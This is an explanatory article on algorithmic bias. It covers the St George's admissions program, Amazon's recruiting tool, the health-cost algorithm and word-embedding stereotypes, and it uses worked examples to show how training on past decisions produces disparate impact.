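# Algorithmic bias as a structural feature of AI systems: how models trained on past data produce disparate impact

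## The claim and the ideas behind it

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system systematically gives worse results to some groups of people than to others. Employers, universities, lenders and courts use computer systems to help decide who gets an interview, a place, a loan or bail. Many of these systems are trained on records of past decisions, and many computer scientists and legal scholars argue that they will reproduce the inequalities in those records unless someone intervenes. On this view, the bias is structural because it results from the ordinary way of building the systems, and it can arise without a prejudiced programmer or a technical fault.

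Two cases recur in that literature: a British medical school's admissions program from the 1980s and a recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned in the 2010s.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's in London and an admissions assessor there, began writing a program to do the first sift of applications. This sift mattered because the school rejected three-quarters of its applicants on the written form alone and made offers to about 70 per cent of those it interviewed, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. Franglen wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote rules to imitate them, and adjusted the rules until, by 1979, the program's scores correlated 90 to 95 per cent with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program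 did all of the initial screening.

The choices that Franglen had imitated favoured white men. The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, a non-European name could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points, and being a woman worsened it by three on average. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), Joe Collier, a senior lecturer who came across the program by chance in late 1986, recalls asking an administrator to change only the sex and ethnicity on one application. In his account, where higher scores were worse, the candidate would get an interview as a white man, with a score of 19, but not as a non-white woman, with a score of 37. The 18-point gap is the sum of the two penalties IEEE Spectrum reports, so Collier's recollection, written down 34 years later, fits that account well.

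Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then handled such complaints. The commission published its findings in February 1988, and a minister confirmed in Parliament that the school had accepted the allegations as proven and revised its procedures (Hansard, *St. George's medical school*, 1988). In *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) wrote that as many as 60 applicants in 2,000 each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. They also stressed that the program had introduced no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system".

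St George's nonetheless had a better record on race than most London medical schools. About 12 per cent of its students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5 per cent at the Westminster Medical School. A school can use a discriminatory screening program and still have a comparatively diverse intake, and Lowry and Macpherson pointed out that the make-up of a student body means little without knowing who applied.

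People inside the school knew about the bias. The administrator, William Evans, had raised it in 1984, and Collier quotes an internal memo in which a manager told Evans to keep the matter confidential. When an internal review noticed that the program gave weight to names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that the rules came from data on previous admissions and would make only a marginal difference. He cited the past data as a reassurance, but later writers would treat it as the source of the problem.

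### Amazon's résumé tool

Franglen wrote his rules by hand, but a generation later Amazon's engineers let software derive rules from examples. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five unnamed people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh had worked since 2014 on a tool that would give applicants one to five stars. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Amazon had received these résumés over ten years, mostly from men.

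By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool did not rate candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that men used more often on engineering résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these particular terms, but Dastin's sources said the models could still sort people in other discriminatory ways. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

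According to Dastin's report, Amazon's models were trained on résumés mostly from men and learned to penalize signs that a candidate was a woman. Engineers found some of those signs but could not be sure they had found them all. The evidence is limited for such a well-known case. Nobody has published selection rates for men and women under the tool, so the size of the disparity is unknown. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources described its results as close to random.

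### What a trained model is

A trained model is a decision rule that software has derived from examples. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes a learning algorithm in *How Big Data Is Unfair* (2014) as one that takes past instances of a decision problem, the training data, and produces a rule for future instances. Each attribute in the data, such as a degree, a job title or a word on a résumé, is a feature. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as "hired" or "rated good by a manager". Training finds which combinations of features go with which labels. Some features, such as attendance at a women's college, are proxies, meaning they carry information about group membership without naming it.

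The label a model is trained to predict is seldom what the employer cares about. An employer wants people who will do the job well, but its records show whom it hired or whom managers rated highly, so a model trained on those records predicts hiring or ratings.

A base rate is the share of a group that has a given outcome. Suppose an employer's files cover 1,000 men, of whom it hired 300, and 500 women, of whom it hired 50. The base rate for "hired" is 30 per cent among the men and 10 per cent among the women. If a model fits these files closely and its features let it tell the two groups apart, even indirectly, its predicted chance of being hired will on average be three times as high for men as for women. Prejudiced recruiters, a difference in relevant experience, or a mixture of the two could have produced this gap, and the hiring totals would be the same in each case.

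A stereotype here is a learned association between a group and a trait that a person or model applies to individuals regardless of their own records. The base rate in the example is a fact about the files. It becomes a stereotype when a woman gets a lower score than a man with matching experience because of what happened to other women.

### Two kinds of discrimination

A protected group is made up of people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 listed race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Later federal and state laws added others, including age, disability, pregnancy and sexual orientation.

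Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of such a characteristic. British and EU law call it direct discrimination. The St George's program is a clear example because it worked out an applicant's race and sex and adjusted the score accordingly. This was disparate treatment even though Franglen was copying a pattern and may have meant no harm.

Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in Britain and the EU, is harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. It is unlawful if the employer cannot justify the rule. A preference for résumés with the verb "executed" doesn't mention sex, but it will disadvantage women if fewer of them use that word. Amazon's tool, which penalized the word "women's", shows how close disparate impact can be to direct discrimination, because such a penalty is barely neutral.

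### From biased designers to ordinary data

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave the most influential early account of bias in software in their 1996 paper *Bias in Computer Systems*. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and they sorted bias by its source.

- Preexisting bias has its roots in society, in institutions, practices and attitudes that exist before anyone designs the system. One of their examples was a program that encoded the British Nationality Act, under which a man counted as the father of only his legitimate children. The software applied the law faithfully, with the law's unequal treatment inside it.
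- Technical bias comes from the constraints of the technology. A flight-booking screen has room for only a few options, so whatever rule orders the list will favour the airlines that it places first.
- Emergent bias appears only in use, when a system meets people or circumstances that its designers did not plan for. A selection test built for native speakers of a language acquires it once an employer starts recruiting abroad.

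St George's and Amazon are both mainly cases of preexisting bias, but the bias entered the two systems differently. Franglen studied his colleagues' habits and turned them into rules that anyone could have read. At Amazon, as far as is known, nobody wrote down a preference for men.

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by the data ethics scholar Solon Barocas and the lawyer Andrew Selbst, took up that second route. It argued that discrimination can enter data mining, the search for useful patterns in large datasets, through the routine steps of defining what to predict, collecting examples and choosing features. It described such discrimination as almost always an unintentional "emergent property" of the algorithm's use. (The phrase resembles Friedman and Nissenbaum's third category, but here it means that no programmer chose the outcome.) *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (July 2015),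 which the two prepared for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, gave the example of an employer that had consistently rejected people with degrees from women's or historically black colleges. A computer trained on those decisions could learn to do the same. That year, Amazon found that its own models marked down graduates of women's colleges.

They told the Commission that data mining could reduce discrimination by basing decisions on stronger evidence and leaving less room for individual prejudice, which is close to what Franglen had hoped for. They considered deliberate misuse a smaller worry because an employer who wants to discriminate has simpler ways to do it.

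Critics of data mining object to different things. In *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, Barocas sorted their complaints into hidden intent, avoidable error, and the perpetuation of inequality by accurate predictions. The structural claim covers error and perpetuation but leaves intent aside. The difference between those two matters for any remedy, because better data may correct errors but will not stop accurate predictions from perpetuating inequality.

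### How strong is the claim?

Writers on algorithmic bias make three claims that need very different evidence, and they move between them, often without saying so: that a model trained on past decisions *can* produce disparities between groups, that it does so *by default*, and that the disparity is *unavoidable*.

One well-documented case is enough to show that disparity can happen. St George's is such a case for rules fitted to human choices, supported by an official inquiry and the school's own admission. Amazon's tool suggests, on weaker evidence, that disparity can also happen with models that learn their own rules. Because the claim is only that disparity can happen, examples of fair systems can't refute it, but it is also of little help to an employer who wants to know whether a particular product is likely to discriminate.

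The disputed claim, and the one that "structural" implies, is that disparity is the normal result of training on past data. Hardt set out to refute the belief that machine learning is "fair by default", but added that he did not think it inevitably unfair. His position falls slightly short of the disputed claim, which needs support from both a mechanism that operates in ordinary training and measurements from tools that were not chosen because they had failed. News stories are poor evidence because a résumé tool that treated men and women alike would not have made the news. Comparisons of selection rates across many employers are better, as are experiments that change only an applicant's apparent identity, like Collier's. It would weaken the claim if tools built without special care mostly showed no gap, or showed gaps that favoured different groups in different products.

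The claim also depends heavily on what counts as an intervention. Barocas and Selbst cite Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and work was among the best predictors, but dropped it because where people live is often linked to race. If most vendors make similar adjustments, unadjusted models rarely reach the market, so an even-handed product is not evidence against the claim. Anyone defending the claim should say beforehand which precautions are normal practice and which are interventions.

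A disparity that arises by default does not mean that the model is worse than the people it replaces. At St George's the program and the panel agreed closely, so returning the screening to the same assessors would probably have changed little.

Few researchers say outright that disparate impact is unavoidable, though some phrasing comes close. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, writes that reproducing the demographics of the existing workforce is "virtually guaranteed". But she is referring only to tools that look for résumés resembling those in the training data, and an employer can choose another target. Barocas and Selbst are more guarded, saying that when past discrimination has shaped the data, there is often no obvious way to correct it. Amazon's decision to abandon its tool is weak evidence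 for any stronger claim, because the tool was also failing to find qualified people. A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence, as would a long run of failures by competent teams who had tried to remove the gap. A single tool that closed the gap and still predicted something the employer needed would disprove the claim, at least for that kind of gap. Each disparity may be avoidable even if all of them can't be avoided at once, since a tool can select men and women at equal rates and still make more mistakes about one group than the other.

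## How past decisions become unequal predictions

In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst named four points where ordinary training on past data can produce disparity: the definition of the problem, the examples, the level of detail in the features, and proxies. Other researchers have studied two more: an employer learns how people perform only if it hires them, and a model's decisions become part of the data for the next model. A made-up example shows how several of these combine.

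### A worked example

An employer had 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and half of each group was qualified. Its managers approved 80 per cent of the qualified applicants in A, 60 per cent of those in B, and nobody else. That made 400 approvals from A and 300 from B, so the selection rates (the share of each group's applicants who were approved) were 40 and 30 per cent. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 0.75.

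The employer now deletes the column that records each person's group and trains a model on the remaining data to predict approval. The files still show whether each person is qualified and whether they belong to a certain club. Club membership has nothing to do with the job, but 80 per cent of people in group A are members, compared with 20 per cent in group B. These rates are the same for qualified and unqualified people within each group.

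Of the 500 qualified members, 400 come from A and 100 from B. The managers approved 320 of those from A and 60 of those from B, or 76 per cent overall. Of the 500 qualified non-members, 100 come from A and 400 from B, and the managers approved 80 from A and 240 from B, or 64 per cent overall. A model that fits the files well will therefore score a qualified member at 0.76 and a qualified non-member at 0.64. If the employer fills 500 places from a new pool with the same make-up, taking the highest scores first, every place goes to a member. A gets 400 places and B gets 100, and the impact ratio falls from 0.75 under the managers to 0.25.

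Deleting the group column did not protect B, because club membership carries much of the same information. The managers favoured A, so anything more common in A is correlated with approval, and the model learns these correlations in training. If the column had stayed, the model would have scored A's qualified applicants at 0.80 and B's at 0.60, and A would have taken all 500 places. The deletion made the outcome less extreme, but B still did far worse than under the managers.

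The cut-off widens the disparity between the groups. The model's average scores for A and B are closer together than the managers' approval rates were, because membership is only a rough guide to group. The scores imply 368 approvals from A and 332 from B, a ratio of 0.90. But places are filled from the top score down, so a 12-point gap puts every qualified member ahead of every non-member. The disparity therefore depends on how scarce the places are. With 700 places, as many as the managers approved, all the qualified members get in along with 200 non-members drawn by lot, and the ratio is 0.59.

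### Choosing what to predict

The employer in the example wanted qualified people but trained its model to predict approval. Real employers must also turn a word like "good" into something they can measure, such as sales, length of service or a manager's rating. Barocas and Selbst pointed out that reasonable people will disagree about the definition and that each definition can affect protected groups differently. They concluded that an employer has to consider the likely disparity before choosing one. Some vendors predict the employer's own preferences. *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (Kim, 2017) describes a company that analyses a firm's past hiring and then recommends only the applicants it expects to interest the firm.

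Label bias is a systematic gap between the recorded outcome and the outcome that matters. For example, an employer may have rated disabled workers below colleagues who performed equally well. This bias can't be detected from the ratings alone, and the model is trained to predict them as if they were accurate.

The best-documented case comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year in the United States. The program did not use race and predicted each patient's medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims. The health system automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted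 risk and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial system, but these researchers had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the white patients' average of 3.8. This count could be misleading on its own because diagnoses depend partly on access to doctors, but blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

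Yet the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate cost predictions understated their relative need for care. The researchers suggest several reasons for the cost gap, including poverty, difficulty in getting to a clinic, doctors' attitudes and patients' distrust of the health system. An employer that checks a hiring model only against the label it was trained on could miss the same kind of error.

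To see how much the label mattered, the team trained three new models in the same way and changed only what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0 per cent when it predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions. The models differed much less in performance. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5 per cent of all costs under the total-cost model and 12.1 per cent under the chronic-conditions model, the largest such difference the team found.

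The study's most quoted figure is a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent in the Black share of patients put forward automatically. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. But the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which nobody knows in advance. With a model trained to predict those illnesses, the Black share reached only 26.7 per cent.

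The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, and they left the rest of the model's design unchanged. At a given score, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell by 84 per cent, from 48,772 to 7,758.

That repair was possible because the records held a better measure of need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a newer method meant to find a bad label before anyone builds the full system. Its developers tried it on the health-cost problem with 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available, and report that this was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. The method still needs a better label to choose from, which an employer does not have if its only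 record of performance is a prejudiced manager's rating.

### People missing from the records

A sound label does not help if the examples come from an unrepresentative group of people. Barocas cites Street Bump, an app that detected potholes in Boston using motion sensors in drivers' phones. Fewer people in poorer areas owned smartphones, so the app was likely to under-report potholes there, and a city that relied on it would have sent too few repair crews. An employer's files similarly leave out people it never tried to recruit and contain few members of a group it has turned away. Kim notes that errors in individual records may also affect some groups more than others.

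A small sample can cause harm when different features predict success in groups A and B. Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, so a pattern that holds for 50 people has little influence on the model compared with one that holds for 950. Barocas and Selbst imagine a job in which a few older employees excel but have different credentials and backgrounds from the many younger employees who also do well. If the same features predict success in both groups, a model fitted mostly to A will work for B too.

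Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) analyzed this imbalance mathematically in *When majority rules, minority loses*. They showed that when groups differ in size and in how much their data vary, the model that best fits all the data lies close to a "stereotypical" one that neglects features specific to the minority. Ordinary training tends to pick up the majority's traits, and they derived a minimum amount of additional training needed to get beyond them. They illustrated the result with deep-learning experiments on tables and images. A developer who stops training once overall accuracy levels off may therefore stop too early for the minority, even if the data would have supported a better model.

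### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some outcomes are missing from the data because of an earlier decision. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. A bank does not find out whether the people it refused would have repaid a loan, and an employer can review the work only of people it hired. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a test on the available data measures a model's error only among the people whom earlier decision-makers released or approved.

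Selective labels make a model's predictions unreliable for the people whom past managers rejected, but they do not by themselves determine which group is disadvantaged. If managers held applicants from group B to a higher standard at interview, the ones they hired will be unusually strong, and a model trained on those employees' performance without the interview notes may overrate later applicants from B. If managers hired hardly anyone from B, the model has almost no data on the group and will extrapolate from group A.

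Past decisions also make the disparity hard to measure. According to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), it is naive to compare groups only among the people accepted. The outcome for a rejected person may exist but stay hidden, or it may never occur, as with the job performance of someone who was not hired. A second model can predict the missing outcomes, but its predictions for rejected people are hard to check. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what an analyst can still infer about the best attainable combinations of accuracy and fairness when outcomes are incomplete, and with what statistical confidence. Comparing selection rates avoids this problem because an employer knows whom it selected.

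### Coarse features and proxies

Accurate features can still be too coarse. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's college, which may be a poor measure of job skills. Members of some protected groups graduate from well-regarded colleges at lower rates, so a model that relies on reputation will overlook more of the able people in those groups. Barocas and Selbst call this a problem of granularity. More detailed information can help. They report that some companies have used public data to find skilled people whom others missed, and that this made employers' workforces more diverse. But this information costs more money to obtain than the name of a college, which employers get for free.

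A proxy can be informative about both the job and the group, as commuting distance was in Evolv's predictions of who would quit. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, uses the term "redundant encodings" for legally protected information that reappears in other features. He sees no obvious way to say how strongly a feature must correlate with the protected characteristic to warrant concern. Deleting the protected characteristic, the usual precaution, leaves these encodings in place. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, concludes that blocking such information will rarely protect a group.

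Biased labels make the choice of features more important. Many developers give a model all the data they have, on the theory that useless data does no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, showed that this theory can fail when the label is a flawed stand-in for the true outcome. Compare people who are alike in every other feature. If the extra feature goes with a higher recorded outcome but a lower true one, or the reverse, then adding it improves predictions of the label and worsens predictions of the truth. The same holds if the feature has no relation to the true outcome at all. (Their proof of this simple rule assumes that the feature enters the prediction linearly.)

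Their example uses arrests as a stand-in for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences go unnoticed there. Where people live may have little effect on whether they offend, but it affects whether they are caught. A model that includes neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the person in the heavily policed area, but it would be wrong to read that prediction as a sign that this person will commit more crime.

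The three researchers also reexamined the health-cost case, using the synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 128 measures of current health, and the other added past costs and demographic details, for a total of 150 measures. The smaller model identified more patients with at least three chronic diseases at every program size, and it selected more Black patients.

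Club membership in the worked example meets the condition for exclusion. It is associated with approval among qualified applicants but has no bearing on qualification, so the employer would lose nothing by dropping it. The test is hard to apply in practice because it requires knowing how a feature relates to the true outcome, which the records lack. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate the later offences for their study of 25,918 felony arrests, and which model did better depended on what they assumed about the link between neighbourhood and crime. They also found that the conventional advice that more information is better holds if the errors in a label are random and independent.

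### When a model exaggerates a skew

Bias amplification means that a model's output is more skewed than its training data. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that a model predicting a label at different rates for men and women shows no amplification if the rates match those in the data. A model can therefore show no amplification and still reproduce every past inequality in its training data.

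*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the measure with systems that describe photographs. In one training set, the cook was a man in 33 per cent of the cooking pictures, but in the trained system's descriptions of new pictures, the figure was 16 per cent. The skew grew by an average of 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities and 3.6 points across 66 kinds of object. It grew more where it was already large, by 7.2 points for activities in which one sex made up over 70 per cent of the people and by 8.1 points for objects with a similar imbalance. Only 46 per cent of the activities showed any amplification, compared with 66 per cent of the objects.

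The cause resembles the cut-off in the worked example. Suppose a system cannot determine from a blurred picture whether the cook is a man or a woman, and two-thirds of the cooks in its training data are women. It will be right most often if it answers "woman" every time, but then it labels all the cooks as women instead of two-thirds of them. Clearer evidence in each picture would reduce this exaggeration. The photograph task was hard, and the system correctly described both the activity and the people or things involved only about 24 per cent of the time, so relying on what was common could improve its accuracy.

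Zhao and colleagues left open whether other kinds of model would amplify more or less. Later work suggests that the amount of amplification depends on design. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) gives a mathematical account in which it depends on interactions among the number of parameters, the penalty that keeps a model simple, the number of features, the imbalance between groups and the noise in the labels. Bachoc and colleagues add the length of training. On these accounts, two competent teams could start from the same records and produce tools with different disparities. Amplification is therefore a risk of ordinary training, but the data alone do not determine its size.

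### Feedback from the model's own decisions

A deployed model affects which data its owner collects next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves that this can go wrong in a simple model of police patrols. One officer covers two districts, and an urn holds red balls for one district and black balls for the other. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random and goes to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, he or she adds another ball of that colour to the urn. The chance of adding a red ball is thus the share of red balls multiplied by the crime rate in the red district. The officer visits a district with more balls more often, so he or she finds more crimes there and adds more balls of its colour.

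If the two districts have equal crime rates, the long-run share of patrols is random and depends on how many balls of each colour there were at the start, so the system never arrives at equal estimates for the two districts. If one district has a crime rate of 10 per cent and the other 11 per cent, the officer will eventually go only to the second, with probability 1. If patrols were proportional to crime, the officer would go there about 52 per cent of the time.

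The team also ran simulations with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. If patrols had been proportional to crime, 56.7 per cent of police would have gone to the district with more crime of the two studied, but the urn model eventually sent all of them there. PredPol, a commercial program that several American cities used, fluctuated widely and did not settle on the correct rates. Adding crimes that residents had reported reduced the error but did not remove it. The team corrected the error by discarding records in proportion to patrols, so that if police go to a district 90 per cent of the time, the system ignores 90 per cent of the crimes they find there. This repair assumes that police discover crime, and residents report it, at its true rate, but Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that the area and type of crime skew reporting.

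They say hiring has the same problem, but the comparison only partly holds. Patrols concentrate more and more in the same places because the system counts crimes without adjusting for how often police visit. An employer that tracks the success rate of its hires, rather than their number, would avoid that error but would still learn nothing about the people it never hires. Kim makes the related point that feedback can compound employers' mistakes because they have limited opportunities to discover them.

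If the employer in the worked example retrains its model on the 500 selections the first model made, the new model will learn from data in which every qualified member was selected and no qualified non-member was. The gap between the two groups will have grown from 12 percentage points to 100. The original managers approved 64 per cent of qualified non-members, but the new model will score them no higher than unqualified applicants.

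### When no disparity arises

None of these mechanisms produces a disparity under all conditions. Small changes to the worked example reduce or remove it. In each row below, the model ranks a new pool of applicants and the employer breaks ties at random, so the numbers are averages.

| Change to the example | Places | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 500 | 400 | 100 | 0.25 |
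| Employer keeps the group column | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| More places | 700 | 440 | 260 | 0.59 |
| A place for every qualified applicant | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| Employer deletes the club column too | 500 | 250 | 250 | 1 |
| Half of each group belongs to the club | 500 | 250 | 250 | 1 |
| Managers approved 70% of the qualified in both groups | 500 | 250 | 250 | 1 |

The disparity in the example required past unequal treatment, a feature that carried information about group, and fewer places than qualified people. The claim that disparity arises by default is plausible for hiring because jobs are scarce, résumés contain many clues to identity, and many employers have a history of unequal treatment. But whether each condition holds depends on the employer, and the claim is weaker where one is missing.

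Disparity can also arise from fair labels. Suppose that 40 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B are qualified, and that the managers approved every qualified person. The files show 400 approvals from A and 300 from B, as before. A model that has the qualification column gives all 700 qualified people the same score, and a random draw among them for 500 places selects about 286 from A and 214 from B. The impact ratio is 0.75, the same as the ratio between the two groups' qualification rates.

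If the qualification column is removed, the model has only club membership to go on. 38 per cent of members are qualified, compared with 32 per cent of non-members, so the model again fills all 500 places with members and the ratio falls back to 0.25. Only 190 of the 500 people selected are qualified. Nobody in this version has treated anyone unfairly. The extra disparity arises because club membership is too coarse to separate qualified people from unqualified ones, which harms the employer as well as group B.

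Barocas and Selbst similarly distinguished models that are "not good enough", because they misjudge people, from models that are "too good", because they pick up real differences in the trait the employer wants. To tell the two apart, an employer needs a measure of ability that does not depend on its managers' past choices, much as Obermeyer and colleagues needed test results as well as bills. Real differences in qualifications may result from discrimination elsewhere, such as in schools, in which case the disparity will remain even if the employer's records are accurate.

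## How language models learn stereotypes and how later training changes them

The hiring models described so far learn from outcomes that somebody recorded, such as a manager's approval. A language model can learn from ordinary text without such records. The training program hides a word, has the model predict it from the words nearby, compares the prediction with the hidden word, and adjusts the model to improve its predictions. The model picks up associations between groups and traits even though no one labels either.

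### Associations from neighbouring words

The simplest product of this training is a word embedding, which represents each word as a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers. At first the numbers are arbitrary. Suppose "nurse" often appears near "she" in the training text, and "engineer" near "he". The program predicts those neighbours better if it gives "nurse" numbers like those of other words that appear near "she", such as "woman" and "mother". After enough text, "nurse" lies closer to "woman" than "engineer" does, even if no writer said that nurses should be women. The program learns that nurses work in hospitals in the same way, and nothing in the procedure separates that useful fact from the stereotype.

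GloVe, a set of embeddings that Stanford researchers released in 2014, gets a similar result by counting how often words occur within ten words of each other and compressing the counts into vectors. The largest version drew on about 840 billion words of web text. Compression strengthens patterns that are faint in the raw counts, and words that tend to have the same neighbours can get similar vectors even if they never appear side by side.

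### The Word Embedding Association Test

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) looked for human stereotypes in GloVe word vectors. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words into categories. Most people sort faster when flowers share a response key with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of association. Caliskan and colleagues instead measured association by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

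Their test takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as men's and women's names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career and family words. Each target word w receives an association score:

s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

The effect size d then measures how far apart the two sets of targets are:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over X and Y together

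Here is a small calculation with made-up cosines.

| Name | Mean cosine with career words | Mean cosine with family words | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Paul | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Amy | 0.22 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Lisa | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |

The men's names average 0.06 and the women's −0.04, a gap of 0.10. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.054, so d is 1.86. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the test shuffles the names between the two sets and recalculates. There are only six ways to split four names between the two sets. The real split gives the largest gap, which would happen by chance one time in six. With eight names in each set, there are 12,870 possible splits, and if the real one gave the largest gap, that would be strong evidence against chance.

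Caliskan and colleagues used word lists from earlier psychological studies and reproduced every association they tested. Some of their results are below, beside the effect sizes from the original studies of people.

| Targets | Attributes | People | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American and African American names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
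| Male and female names | Career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths and arts | Male and female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science and arts | Male and female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Young and old people's names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The two columns of numbers are not comparable, because the "subjects" in the second are words rather than people. So GloVe's 1.81 for careers does not mean it is more sexist than the public.

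The effect size has other limits. Small differences between scores can produce a value near its maximum of 2. If every score in the made-up example were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.86. The test also measures only relative closeness, so old people's names could be nearer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones and still score worse than young people's names. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

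Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) made a stronger claim in an early draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. They wrote that bias should be "the expected result" when even an unbiased algorithm extracts regularities from data. The published title dropped "necessarily". The evidence came from ready-made embeddings trained in the ordinary way, so it supports the claim that stereotypes arise by default but can't show that they are unavoidable.

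### Accurate and inaccurate associations

Some of the associations GloVe learned were accurate. Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly it linked 50 occupations with women and the share of women in those jobs in the United States in 2015. An embedding that places "nurse" near "woman" summarizes the workforce fairly well, but using that summary to judge an individual applicant is stereotyping.

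Other associations are wrong even on average. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied age because they could check it against the US census, which shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. In nearly 1.4 million images and video clips from five online platforms, including Google and Wikipedia, women looked younger than men. Women in sales were older than men in every census year the team examined, but Google's images showed the men as older.

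The researchers found the same distortion in nine language models. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the social categories most associated with men were also those most associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87. The team then had ChatGPT write about 40,000 résumés for men's and women's names across 54 occupations. According to Nature Asia, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average, and when it graded the résumés, it rated older men above women. The age gap is small, and the correlation and the résumés come from different models, so the study does not show that the association between men and old age caused the gap. But that association is not an accurate picture of the workforce.

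### What pretraining absorbs and post-training rewards

Large language models extend the method behind word embeddings. They compute a new vector for a word such as "nurse" from each context, instead of keeping one fixed vector. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. Its score improves when it matches what people wrote, whether that was a fact, a joke or an insult. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) note in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that web text includes parodies of Black Americans' speech, which link the dialect to the traits the parodist mocks.

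Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In its most common form, human raters judge the model's responses and developers train it towards those the raters prefer. Raters mark down responses that endorse racist claims, so these become rare, but bias that no rater recognises goes uncorrected. Hofmann and colleagues observe that common datasets of human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of two dialects equally.

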